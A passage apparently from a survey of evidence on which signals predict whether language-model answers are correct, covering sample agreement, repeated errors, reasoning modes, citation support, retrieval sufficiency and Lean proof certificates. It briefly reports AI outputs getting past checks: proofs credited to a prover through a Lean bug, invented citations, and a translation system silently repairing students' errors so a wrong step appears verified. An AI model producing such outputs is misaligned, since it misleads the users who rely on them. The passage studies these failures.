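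Some of the agreement on GPQA came from an option's position instead of its content. When Ding shuffled the options, GPT-4.1's majority answer had the same content as before on only 56% of the questions, and mini's did on 35%. Both models tended to avoid option D whatever it contained. Reordering the options between attempts can reveal this effect, which would go unnoticed if a question were sampled fifty times in one fixed order.

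Ding also compared agreement with stated confidence, using mini and 50 GPQA questions, and neither was clearly better on questions this hard. Agreement had the higher rank correlation with correctness, at 0.31 against 0.21. Stated confidence had the better (lower) area under the risk-coverage curve, at 0.30 against 0.44, but mini gave a usable confidence number for only 39 of the questions.

### Errors that repeat every time

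Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, compared a model's answer at a temperature of zero with 15 further samples at 0.5. They called a wrong answer a self-consistent error if all 15 samples meant the same thing as that answer. They found that, among Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. As models improve, checking whether their samples agree therefore misses a growing share of their remaining errors.

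They then tested how well several scores separated right answers from each kind of error. On inconsistent errors, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, the best of the methods that needed no training. On self-consistent errors, its AUROC was 0.36 to 0.54. This drop follows almost directly from the definition, because answers that all mean the same thing have an entropy of zero and no right answer can score lower. But P(True) still had an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.75 on self-consistent errors, so a model's assessment of its own answer can contain some information about errors it repeats every time.

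Newer models repeat many of their errors as well. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, gave GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 questions about finance, most of them from professional exams. They changed each prompt in ten ways rather than resampling it. The changes included rewording it, translating it, reordering the options and adding irrelevant text. They scored the consistency of the answers from 0 to 1. Of the wrong answers, 60% scored at least 0.8, and in 78% of those cases the model gave the same wrong answer to every version.

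That sounds as if consistency were useless, but about 90% of all the answers were that consistent. The counts in the paper give these error rates:

| Consistency | Answers | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or more | 20,792 | 1,213 | 5.8% |
| Below 0.8 | 2,378 | 801 | 33.7% |

An inconsistent answer had about eight times the odds of being wrong as a consistent one. An operator who withheld the inconsistent tenth of answers would raise accuracy from 91.3% to 94.2%, but would still release most of the errors. A stricter cutoff would catch few more, because 5.05% of all answers were wrong but perfectly consistent, compared with 5.24% that were wrong but passed the 0.8 cutoff.

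### The effect of reasoning

*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tested two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 32 billion parameters, with reasoning switched on and off. Each model answered each of 1,171 questions eight times in each mode. A model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, are the same in both modes, so this design separates the effect of reasoning from the differences in size and training that affect comparisons between a reasoning model and an ordinary chat model.

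To measure how much the errors pile up, Althoubi used a collision index, the chance that two wrong attempts at a question, picked at random, give the same answer. If n attempts are wrong and nₐ of them give the wrong answer a:

collision index = Σₐ nₐ(nₐ − 1) ÷ [n(n − 1)]

Suppose two of eight attempts give the right answer, 25, while four give 40 and two give 45. The six wrong attempts have an index of (4 × 3 + 2 × 1) ÷ (6 × 5), or 0.47, and 40 wins the vote. If the six wrong attempts had all given different answers, the index would be 0 and the right answer would win with two votes.

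Althoubi also counted the questions on which fewer than half of the attempts were right. These are the only questions where the result of the vote can depend on how the wrong answers are spread, since a right answer given in more than half of the attempts always wins. The table gives both measures for the smaller model. MATH-500 and AMC, like AIME, are sets of mathematics problems.

| Question set | Collision index, reasoning off | Collision index, reasoning on | Mostly wrong, reasoning off | Mostly wrong, reasoning on |
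|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 11.4% | 3.4% |
| AIME | 0.14 | 0.26 | 79.8% | 17.0% |
| AMC | 0.22 | 0.25 | 30.5% | 6.0% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.65 | 0.77 | 47.0% | 33.9% |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.60 | 0.75 | 21.4% | 15.0% |

Reasoning raised the collision index on all five sets for both the smaller and the larger model. Many of these ten differences are within sampling error, so the evidence is that they all go in the same direction. A reasoning model gets fewer questions wrong, and those may be the ones with the most tempting wrong answers, which could also raise the index. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison using only questions that both modes got wrong at least twice. One of the ten comparisons had too few such questions, and the index rose in the other nine.

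The experiment doesn't explain why this happens. One plausible reason is that longer reasoning removes careless slips, which lead to many different answers, but not misunderstandings, which lead to the same wrong answer each time.

The same reasoning also makes the model right more often. Averaged over both models and all five sets, the share of questions answered wrong on most attempts fell from 37% to 14%. Voting is less effective on such questions when the model repeats the same wrong answer, but there are far fewer of these questions, so the two effects roughly cancel. Across eight models, four with reasoning and four without, a vote over eight attempts removed about a quarter of the errors on MATH-500 in both groups.

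Agreement was slightly worse at separating correct answers from incorrect ones when reasoning was on. On MATH-500, its AUROC fell from 0.952 to 0.918 for the smaller model and from 0.956 to 0.939 for the larger one. On the other sets combined, it fell from 0.869 to 0.805 for the smaller model and from 0.893 to 0.830 for the larger one. Agreement still separated the answers well with reasoning on, and its AUROCs were higher than those in the TriviaQA comparison, although the questions and models differ.

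Multiple-choice tests also make agreement look weaker than it is, because no score based on a model's output can separate lucky guesses from unlucky ones. Gemma 3 12B was right on 38.6% of its usable GPQA answers, where random guessing would give 25%. If each answer is either reliably correct or a random guess, about 18% are reliably correct, and more than half of the right answers are lucky guesses. Althoubi calculates that even an ideal score would then have an AUROC of only 0.735, compared with 0.605 for agreement.

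Reasoning may also reverse how answer probability relates to correctness. Althoubi trained a simple model to predict correctness from six scores, including agreement and answer probability. For the smaller Qwen3 model, answer probability had a weight of +0.129 with reasoning off and −0.176 with reasoning on, so with reasoning on, a higher probability lowered the predicted chance that an answer was correct. For the larger model, the weight was negative in both modes. These weights measure what answer probability adds to the other five scores, not how well it predicts correctness alone, and they come from a single fit without error margins. They are consistent with the earlier finding that a long chain of reasoning has usually settled the answer before the model writes it.

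### Votes that make an answer less accurate

When a model's most common answer to a question is wrong, taking more samples makes the majority vote more likely to be wrong. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) measured how often this happens on GPQA Diamond with two small models that don't reason at length. A vote over 64 samples was less likely to be right than a single sample on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B.

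Average accuracy nevertheless rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama. Voting pushes the chance of a right answer on each question toward 0% or 100%. A question that the model gets right 20% of the time can lose at most 20 points, while one that it gets right 45% of the time, with its wrong answers scattered, can gain 55. A few large gains outweighed many small losses, so voting was still the better choice for an operator who cares about the total number of right answers.

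High agreement was a weak sign of accuracy here. When at least three-quarters of Qwen's samples agreed, the majority answer was right 52.5% of the time, compared with 33.9% when fewer than half agreed. For Llama, the figures were 28.6% and 30.4%, but Llama was barely better than random guessing overall.

Althoubi tested seven ways of giving more weight to the attempts in which the model was more confident. Across eight models and five question sets, none of the 280 combinations clearly beat a plain majority vote. The weighted vote gave the same answer as the majority vote 98.5% of the time.

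Bahuguna offers a likely reason. Even when one of Qwen's samples disagreed with the majority, the model typically gave the letter it chose odds of hundreds of millions to one over any other option. Right answers had such extreme odds slightly more often than wrong ones across questions, but there was no detectable difference among attempts at the same question. A confidence score can therefore help an operator decide which questions to leave unanswered, even if it doesn't help them choose between answers to the same question.

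### Agreement between different models

Asking a second model can also catch errors that one model keeps repeating. Agreement between the two is stronger evidence the less often they make the same mistake. Suppose two models are each right 80% of the time on questions with four options. If their errors are independent and spread evenly over the three wrong options, an answer they agree on is right 98% of the time. If they are instead both wrong on 12% of questions, rather than the 4% expected by chance, and pick the same wrong option in 87% of those cases, an answer they agree on is right only 87% of the time.

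In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of them. The vote was at a disadvantage because it included weaker models, but an operator would need marked answers to know which model is best.

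*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option much more often than the one-third of the time expected from random choice among the three wrong options. Agreement on errors was higher for models from the same developer, reaching 97% for two closely related Llama models. It was also higher for more accurate models, so checking an answer with a second model may become less useful as models improve.

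However, two models can agree on a wrong answer more often than random choice would predict because some wrong options are more tempting than others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore compares each pair's shared errors with how often the remaining models choose the same wrong option on that question. The finance study has a similar problem. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 shared 3.5 times as many consistent errors as expected if their errors were independent, but some questions are harder for every model, which would produce shared errors even if the models had no misconception in common.

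Ding partly allowed for this by keeping each model's overall preference for particular option letters. When GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both got a GPQA question wrong, they chose the same option 71% of the time, compared with an expected 38%. The 71% figure comes from only 14 questions, and a few GPQA questions may have the wrong reference answer, which would make two correct models appear to share an error.

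Tan and colleagues found much less overlap. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. That is a share of all of Qwen's self-consistent errors, including those on questions that Llama got right, whereas most of the higher figures count only questions that both models got wrong. Tan and colleagues also used free-form answers, which leave more room for errors to differ.

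Because the overlap was low, Tan and colleagues tried to detect self-consistent errors by feeding one model's answers to a second model and training a classifier on the second model's internal activity. For Qwen2.5-7B's self-consistent errors on science questions, a classifier that used only Qwen's own activity had an AUROC of 0.825. Adding a model with 3 billion parameters raised it to 0.836 with another Qwen model and 0.845 with a Llama model. Adding a model with about 70 billion parameters raised it to 0.869 with Qwen and 0.879 with Llama, so the second model's size mattered more than its family.

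## Are answers backed by retrieved sources more accurate?

Answers tend to be more accurate when retrieved text supports them. Because this text comes from outside the model, it can reveal errors that the model repeats every time. A citation alone is much weaker evidence of accuracy, because many citations don't support the claims they accompany.

### Existence, support, sufficiency and truth

A cited source can exist without supporting the claim it is cited for. It can support the claim even when the retrieved text is not enough to answer the question, and the answer can be false even when the retrieved text is enough. A reader who sees a citation might assume that none of these problems is present.

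A cited source can exist without supporting the claim. In *OpenBioRQ*, Jeong (2026) describes a model that put the efficacy of an mRNA vaccine against symptomatic COVID-19 at about 91% and cited a paper by its number in PubMed, a database of medical research. The number belongs to an eye study that never mentions a vaccine. The efficacy figure was still roughly right, and the model named the correct trial in its text.

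A source can also support a claim without containing enough information to answer the question. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "What country does Ali live in?" A text stating that Ali lives in Paris supports that claim but doesn't settle the country, because there is a Paris in France and another in Texas. If the text adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille, it becomes sufficient, because no train runs from Texas to France.

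Finally, an answer can be false even when the text is sufficient. Joren and colleagues call a text sufficient if it provides a plausible answer to the question, whether or not that answer is correct. They chose this definition so that a system could apply it without already knowing the right answer. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) tests whether small models notice when a sufficient passage is wrong, by replacing the right answer with a plausible wrong one. A model can also misread a sufficient text that is entirely correct.

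An unsupported claim may still be true. *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) separates ungrounded claims, which the retrieved text doesn't support, from refuted claims, which the text contradicts.

### Do the cited sources exist?

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) checked links cited by ten systems from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Depending on the system, 5% to 18% of the links didn't work. Between 3% and 13% of all the links didn't work and also had no copy in the Wayback Machine, a large archive of old web pages, so the researchers concluded that the model had probably invented them. They regard these figures as lower bounds, but the rates could be too high, because a real page that disappeared before anyone archived it would also count as invented.

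Newer chatbots may invent fewer links. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar test to real conversations with ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. It classified between 0.3% and 2% of the citations that came from search results as invented. The two studies used different questions, so the difference may not be due to better models.

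Broken links are also fairly easy to fix. When Rao and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 a tool for checking its links, the share confirmed as broken fell from 16.0% to 0.6%, although the tool couldn't classify about a fifth of the links in the final answers.

### Do the cited sources support the claims?

Jeong audited the citations of three models that used biomedical search tools to answer unsolved research questions. Of 4,863 citations, 0.7% pointed to papers or trials that didn't exist. The language model GLM-5.1 then checked the title and abstract of each real source against the claim it was cited for. It rated 37.4% of the citations as supporting the claim, 46.7% as partly supporting it, and 15.9% as not supporting it at all.

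The last figure depends on the judge. It was 10.6% with Claude Opus 4.7 as the judge, and in a preliminary check, people without medical expertise flagged fewer citations than the models did. But reading the full papers instead of the abstracts gave 16.1% in a sample of 149. The overall rate also mostly reflects one model, DeepSeek-V4, which produced 72% of the real citations. Its rate was 13.1%, compared with 20.2% for Qwen3.6.

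Because the questions have no settled answers, the audit can't show whether claims are false more often when their citations don't support them. Jeong detected no link between these citations and whether the rest of the answer drew on real evidence. They seem to be failures to match a claim with its source, as in the vaccine example.

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, found larger gaps in research reports written by 14 models. They checked whether each link worked, whether the page was on the same topic as the claim, and whether the page supported the specific facts. The last test, called "Fact Check", compares a claim only with its cited page, so a true claim fails if the page doesn't contain it. Nearly all of GPT-5.4's links worked and 93.7% led to relevant pages, but only 47.7% passed the fact check. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest pass rate, at 76.8%.

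Some of these failures may come from the way the test assigns citations to claims. When a citation ends a passage, the program applies it to all the preceding sentences that have no citation of their own. A model that writes three sentences of background and then cites a source for the fourth could therefore fail three times, even if the source fully supports the fourth.

### Do more citations make answers worse?

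Onweller and colleagues report that developers whose models gave more citations had lower fact-check scores. GPT-5 Mini, which they single out for its many citations, scored 38.9%. They suggest that a model combining more pages is more likely to mix up facts from different sources.

Comparing different models can't establish whether citing more sources makes answers less well supported, because the models also differ in their training, writing style and how selectively they cite. Suppose one model gives 5 citations per answer and 80% of them support their claims, while another gives 30 and 50% do. The second model might just be worse at matching claims to sources. Within each model, the answers with more citations could still have better support than those with fewer. To test the effect of citing more, an evaluator has to vary the number of citations within one model while keeping the questions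 the same.

Onweller and colleagues came closer to this by limiting how many times two models could use their search tools. The table shows the share of citations that passed the fact check.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

Differences between models can't explain a decline within each column. But the experiment directly varied the amount of searching, not the number of citations, and a model that searches more may also make more detailed claims, which are harder to support. The results don't include citation counts or error margins, so the sudden drop for GPT-5.4 at 150 calls could be partly chance. They also measure whether the cited pages support a claim, not whether it is true, so a sentence that correctly combines facts from three pages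 may fail when the judge compares it with each page separately.

### Claims with and without support in the same answers

Amani and colleagues measured both support and factuality in conversations donated by 613 people. They split the chatbots' answers into claims that each stated a single fact. A language model checked each claim against the citation immediately after it, then the other citations in the answer, then pages the chatbot had retrieved but not cited. The researchers called a claim ungrounded if none of these pages supported it. A model with web search then rated each claim's factuality from 1 to 5, where 5 is best.

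| Chatbot | Supported by the adjacent citation | Supported by another citation | Supported only by an uncited page | Ungrounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 3.47 | 3.35 | 3.33 | 2.84 |
| Claude | 3.92 | 3.53 | 3.64 | 3.31 |
| Grok | 4.40 | 4.35 | 4.26 | 3.40 |
| DeepSeek | 4.17 | 4.31 | 4.16 | 3.92 |

Ungrounded claims scored lowest on every chatbot, though Claude's average for them is so uncertain (2.51 to 4.20) that the difference could be due to chance. The rows can't be compared with one another, because people asked the chatbots different things and the researchers used different judge models for different platforms.

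For ChatGPT, whether a claim had support mattered more than where that support was. Claims supported only by an uncited page scored 0.14 below claims supported by the adjacent citation, which is within the margin of error. Location mattered more when Amani and colleagues gave GPT-5.3 a fixed set of prompts through its developer interface. Claims supported by the adjacent citation again averaged 3.47, but those supported only by an uncited page averaged 2.88 and ungrounded ones 2.60. Users can't benefit from support on pages that the chatbot doesn't show them.

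These results depend on the judges. Three people checked 30 of the support judgments, and the model's judgments matched the majority view 93% of the time. The researchers report no such check for the factuality scores of individual claims, but they did check a different judge's scores for whole answers. Those scores were within one point of the typical human score in 67% of 30 cases, compared with the 52% expected for two scores picked at random from 1 to 5.

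The judge's web search could also exaggerate the gap. The judge can easily confirm a claim that appears on a retrieved page, possibly by finding the same page. A true claim that appears on few pages is more likely to be ungrounded, and more likely to get a low score because the judge finds nothing about it.

With these caveats, source support passes the trend test. Amani and colleagues didn't measure how confident the chatbots were in each claim, so their results can't show whether source support predicts accuracy better than stated confidence does.

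### Does searching make answers more accurate?

Amani and colleagues also gave four models the same 1,000 prompts and let each model decide when to search. They then repeated the prompts on which a model had searched, with search switched off. The table gives average factuality scores for whole answers, again on a scale of 1 to 5.

| Model | Prompts on which it searched | Same prompts, search off | Prompts on which it chose not to search |
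|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 | 3.50 | 2.81 | 3.97 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.29 | 3.41 | 4.36 |
| Grok-4.3 | 3.81 | 3.30 | 4.42 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 3.13 | 2.50 | 3.85 |

Search raised the scores of three models by 0.5 to 0.7 points and slightly lowered Claude's. Claude searched on 825 of the prompts and GPT-5.3 on 140, so Claude may often have searched unnecessarily.

The last column shows that comparing answers with search to answers without it would be misleading. GPT-5.3 scored lower when it searched than when it didn't, even though searching helped, because it searched on prompts it found harder. A user who noticed more errors in answers with sources might wrongly blame the sources.

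Search was less helpful for difficult medical questions. Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, compared models' conclusions with Cochrane reviews, in which experts assess all the studies on a medical question. They used 268 reviews that appeared after the models' training data ended. A language model split each conclusion into facts and checked them against the review. The researchers then calculated:

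factual precision = share of facts the review supports × (1 − share of facts the review contradicts)

If a conclusion contains ten facts, and the review supports five and contradicts one, its precision is 0.5 × 0.9, or 0.45. Recall is the share of facts in the reviewers' own conclusions that the model's answer covers.

| Model | Precision without search | Precision with search | Recall without search | Recall with search |
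|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.41 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.22 |

With search, precision fell for all three models and recall rose for two. A true fact that the review doesn't mention also lowers precision, so the drop doesn't show that search introduced more false statements. The higher recall may not reflect better reasoning, because the models could find the review itself and repeat its conclusions. When the researchers blocked access to Cochrane reviews, the combined score for precision and recall fell for every system they tested.

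Contradictions are clearer evidence of error. Jung and colleagues gave the same questions to Google's AI Overview and AI Mode and to OpenEvidence, a service for doctors. All three could have used the Cochrane reviews, but 51% to 59% of their conclusions contained at least one fact that contradicted the relevant review. A long conclusion can contain one such fact and be right about everything else, so these figures don't mean that half the conclusions were wrong overall.

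Most of the errors seem to arise after retrieval. Jung and colleagues examined 20 logs of models at work and found that 18 contained mistakes in combining the evidence, while 6 contained mistakes in finding or choosing sources. Some models presented very uncertain evidence as firmer than it was, and some gave effect sizes that didn't appear in any source they had retrieved.

### Combining sufficiency with confidence

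A system can estimate whether its retrieved text is sufficient to answer a question before it releases an answer. In a method that Joren and colleagues introduced in 2024, a language model uses only the question and the retrieved text to classify whether the text provides a definite answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly classified 93% of 115 difficult examples that people had labeled. Developers have since replaced the models used in that study.

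Withholding every answer when the retrieved text is insufficient would discard many right answers. Leading models at the time answered correctly in 35% to 62% of such cases. Often the model had already learned the answer in training. It could also guess right on a yes-or-no question or fill a gap in the text. For example, one question asked who first voiced the character whose series includes the video game *Mickey's Safari in Letterland*. The text described the game and separately noted that Walt Disney had voiced Mickey Mouse, so the model had to infer that the game belonged to the Mickey Mouse series.

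Joren and colleagues therefore combined sufficiency with the model's confidence in a logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the chance of a yes-or-no outcome:

estimated chance of error = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a + b × confidence + c × sufficiency))

Sufficiency is 1 if the text is sufficient and 0 otherwise. For commercial models, confidence is the probability the model gives for its answer in its response. For open models, it is P(True), the probability the model assigns to its own answer being true. The method fits a, b and c to a set of marked answers, and the system withholds answers whose estimated chance of error is too high.

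The researchers then compared this combination with confidence alone, with both methods answering the same share of questions. Adding sufficiency raised accuracy among the answered questions by 2% to 10% for Gemini, GPT and Gemma models. The gain was more than 5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro when it answered about 70% of the questions in HotPotQA, a set based on Wikipedia. There was no gain for Gemma 27B on Musique, whose questions require several linked facts. Gemma was right on only 18.4% of those questions, and the fitted weight on sufficiency, c, was 0, so the combined method was the same as confidence alone.

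The improvement shows that sufficiency can help predict accuracy beyond what the model's confidence already predicts. The experiment doesn't show whether sufficiency alone predicts accuracy better than confidence alone. It may also understate the value of sufficiency, because Joren and colleagues used a smaller judge for this part, which was right on 88% of the labeled examples. The gains may differ in size for current models, which can answer more questions without searching and may use retrieved text differently.

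*SURE-RAG* (2026) replaces the yes-or-no label with a more detailed assessment. A model judges how strongly each retrieved passage supports or refutes the proposed answer, and a small classifier combines the results. The system then calculates:

score = probability that the answer is supported − β × uncertainty

Uncertainty includes disagreement between passages, and β sets how much it counts. The system answers only if "supported" is the most likely verdict and the score is above a cutoff. One strongly supportive passage may therefore not be enough if another contradicts it.

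### Using the structure of the evidence

Another approach is to examine how the retrieved facts relate to one another. *When Does Evidence-Graph Structure Predict Answer Correctness?* (Goswami, 2026) gives the example "What country is Alice's birthplace in?" A system might retrieve "Alice was born in Paris" and "Paris is in France" and answer "France". Both facts may match the question well, but the system may also have retrieved a fact that gives Alice a different birthplace.

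Goswami represents the retrieved facts as a graph, a network of points joined by links. In the main experiment, two facts have a link if they mention the same entity, such as Alice, and the link has more weight if the facts are similar. The system selects the facts that lead to its answer. The method then adds up the weights of all links between a selected fact i and an unselected fact j:

boundary cut = Σ wᵢⱼ

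Suppose the selected fact about Alice's birthplace has a link of weight 0.6 to the conflicting fact, and the selected fact about Paris has a link of weight 0.3 to a fact about the city's population. Adding these weights gives a cut of 0.9. Without the links, the cut would be zero. The system releases answers with a low cut and withholds the rest. The population fact raises the cut even though it doesn't conflict with the answer, so the cut measures how isolated the selected facts are rather than how much the evidence disagrees.

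Goswami tested the method on 400 questions from MemoryAgentBench that require several linked facts. The boundary cut was zero for 71 questions, and all 71 answers were right. Of the 71 answers with the highest retrieval scores, which measure how well the facts match the question, 67.6% were right. Across all coverage levels, average selective accuracy was 0.785 with the boundary cut and 0.736 with the best retrieval score, a difference of 0.049 (95% interval 0.008 to 0.092).

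Much of this advantage came from a simpler signal, which is whether the system completed its chain of facts. The method always ranks answers with incomplete chains last. Goswami applied the same rule to the retrieval scores before calculating the 0.049 difference, which would otherwise have been 0.108. In a rerun of the experiment, the difference shrank to 0.027, and its interval included zero. For the rerun's 246 questions with a complete chain and a cut above zero, ranking answers by the size of the cut gave an average selective accuracy of 0.60, no better than the roughly 0.63 expected from a random order.

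The method also did worse than alternative scores on other tests. On LongMemEval, a test of memory over long conversations, its average selective accuracy was 0.736 when links joined items that were close in time and 0.682 when they joined similar items, compared with 0.887 and 0.890 for the best alternatives. Two items can be close in time or similar in wording without supporting the same answer, so the cut had little to do with whether the answer was right.

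A cut of zero can also be meaningless. On 287 questions about diplomatic relations between countries, from the CoDEx-S collection, the graph broke into disconnected pieces and every answer had a cut of zero, but only 24% of the answers were right. Goswami treats the CoDEx-S results as exploratory because an attempt to reproduce them exactly failed. Errors in identifying entities also weakened the method. In a test on 100 MemoryAgentBench questions, corrupting 5% of the entity mentions reduced accuracy among the zero-cut answers from 100% to 91%, and corrupting 20% reduced it to 72%.

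The method's main attraction is that calculating the cut requires no marked answers. But an operator still needs some to find out whether a low cut means anything in a particular graph.

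## Are answers that pass an outside check more accurate?

Answers that pass a check are usually right more often than answers that fail it. How much a pass should raise a reader's trust depends mainly on how many wrong answers also pass. Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect in terms of odds, which are the chance that an answer is right divided by the chance that it is wrong:

odds after a pass = odds before × (share of right answers that pass ÷ share of wrong answers that pass)

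Suppose an answer has a 50% chance of being right. If a check passes 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, a pass raises that chance to 90%. If the check passed 70% of wrong answers instead of 10%, a pass would raise the chance only to 56%.

The table ranks four checks by how much we learn about an answer when it passes. One is a verdict from the same model that wrote the answer, which isn't an outside check but serves as a baseline for the other three.

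| Check | What a pass rules out | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof accepted by a proof checker | Invalid steps in the proof | Whether the formal statement and its assumptions match the original question |
| Code that passes tests | Failures on the tested inputs | Other inputs, and requirements that no test covers |
| Verdict from another model | Errors that the second model can recognize | Errors that both models make |
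| Verdict from the same model | Slips that the model notices on a second look | Misconceptions that produced the answer in the first place |

### Formal proofs

Mathematicians can write statements and proofs in a formal language such as Lean, where a small program called the kernel checks every step. An invalid proof can pass only if the software has a bug. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes such a bug in older versions of Lean, where a command could report success without a proper kernel check. At least three proofs credited to the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on this bug.

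Stricter checking closes most such loopholes. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tests models on 68 open problems from a collection associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Its checker compiles each submission in isolation, requires the theorem statement to match a trusted copy exactly, allows only Lean's three standard axioms and runs the whole proof through Lean's kernel again. Accepting a proof still requires trusting the kernel, the checker and the software that isolates the submission.

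The kernel doesn't check whether the formal statement matches the question. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example "Every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum." One Lean version doesn't require the set to contain at least one point, which makes the theorem false. Another reverses the order of two conditions, so it means only that for every point there is some point at least as high. That is true because every point is as high as itself, and the kernel would accept a one-line proof of it.

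Widely used test collections contain such defects. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on 13 versions of five Lean benchmarks, about 10,000 problems, and found 398 defects that a machine could certify. Some statements were false, and others had contradictory assumptions, from which anything can be proved. Several versions share problems, so these counts don't give an error rate.

Translation into Lean is less reliable when the original argument is wrong. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' proofs step by step. Experts judged its translations unfaithful for 18 of 1,038 correct steps (2%) and 22 of 117 incorrect ones (19%). In 12 cases the system had silently repaired a small mistake, such as a missing matrix operation, because the Lean statement wouldn't compile otherwise. A proof of the repaired step could then appear to confirm the student's incorrect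 step.

Sometimes the question has several readings. Adamczewski and Bloom mention an Erdős problem about "density", a term with more than one mathematical definition. An AI agent disproved the claim under one definition and proved it under another, and it remains open under a third.

### Forecasts for 100 open conjectures

Khaitan and colleagues studied whether a model could predict which open problems it would solve. On August 12, 2026, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra listed 100 conjectures in geometric analysis, which uses calculus to study curved shapes. It chose problems that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling and gave a probability for each. By September 1 it had attempted them all, using web search, numerical computation and parallel copies of itself.

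The model made these forecasts before attempting the problems, so they don't measure its confidence in a finished proof. A model could be poor at predicting which problems it will solve but good at recognizing when it has solved one.

Khaitan and colleagues excluded 13 problems from the main analysis. Eight already had solutions when the model made its forecasts, three were not clear true-or-false questions, and two were problems the model had answered only as worded in the list. The model solved 9 of the remaining 87 (10.3%), while its average forecast was 61.7%.

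| Forecast | Problems | Average forecast | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0% |

The forecast probabilities were less accurate than a forecast of 50% for every problem would have been, with a Brier score of 0.351 rather than 0.25. But they ranked the problems fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems (23.5%) to which it had given at least a 75% chance, and 5 of the other 70 (7.1%). A mathematician with time for only 17 attempts would have got four solutions by following the forecasts, compared with an average of about two by choosing at random.

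The ranking result is based on only nine successes. A standard large-sample formula gives a rough 95% interval of 0.52 to 0.91 for the AUROC, but this is too narrow because the successes are not independent. One argument solved two related problems, and another solved three. The model also chose the problems itself, so the study can't show how it would have ranked problems it thought it was unlikely to solve.

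### What the certificates add

All nine solutions come with Lean proofs, which Khaitan and colleagues call certificates. The proofs rule out invalid steps hidden in long, plausible arguments, an obvious danger with AI-written mathematics. They don't guarantee that the model solved the intended problem, as the two answers that Khaitan and colleagues rejected show.

The first concerned an equation with an exponent *a*. The list's wording allowed *a* to be zero, which makes the equation hold automatically, so the model could easily find a function that satisfied it and broke the conjecture. The second concerned layered surfaces. The original conjecture requires the layers to have whole-number weights, but the list omitted this condition, and the model's counterexample used fractional weights. Lean accepted both proofs. If the researchers had counted them as successes, the AUROC on the 92 problems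 open at the time of the forecasts would have been 0.660 instead of 0.718.

Khaitan and colleagues also had one model translate each Lean statement back into English and another compare the result with the source. This check caught a missing condition in earlier drafts of two statements. It then passed all 13 files the researchers had formalized, including the two for the rejected answers, so it didn't catch conditions missing from the list's own wording.

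The other limit is that a certificate may assume part of the argument. Lean's main mathematical library lacks much of geometric analysis, so the researchers entered some facts as hypotheses. The paper's abstract mentions this for "a couple of questions", but its appendix describes such hypotheses for eight of the nine solutions. For two problems about magnetic fields, for example, the proof assumes a result that guarantees certain sequences have a limit. The conclusions follow if the assumed facts are true and correctly stated, which a mathematician has to check. Four certificates needed no geometric assumptions, but none of them belongs to the nine solutions, and two belong to the rejected answers.

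A certificate can also prove only part of the answer. The model gave itself an 85% chance of settling a conjecture about a surface called the critical hyperbolic catenoid. It produced a valid Lean proof that reduced the conjecture to the signs of two quantities, but it couldn't establish those signs. Khaitan and colleagues counted the problem as open.

### Code that passes its tests

A test suite runs a program on a limited set of inputs. According to *SWE-ABS* (2026), wrong code can pass either because the tests never run the faulty part or because they run it without checking what matters about the result.

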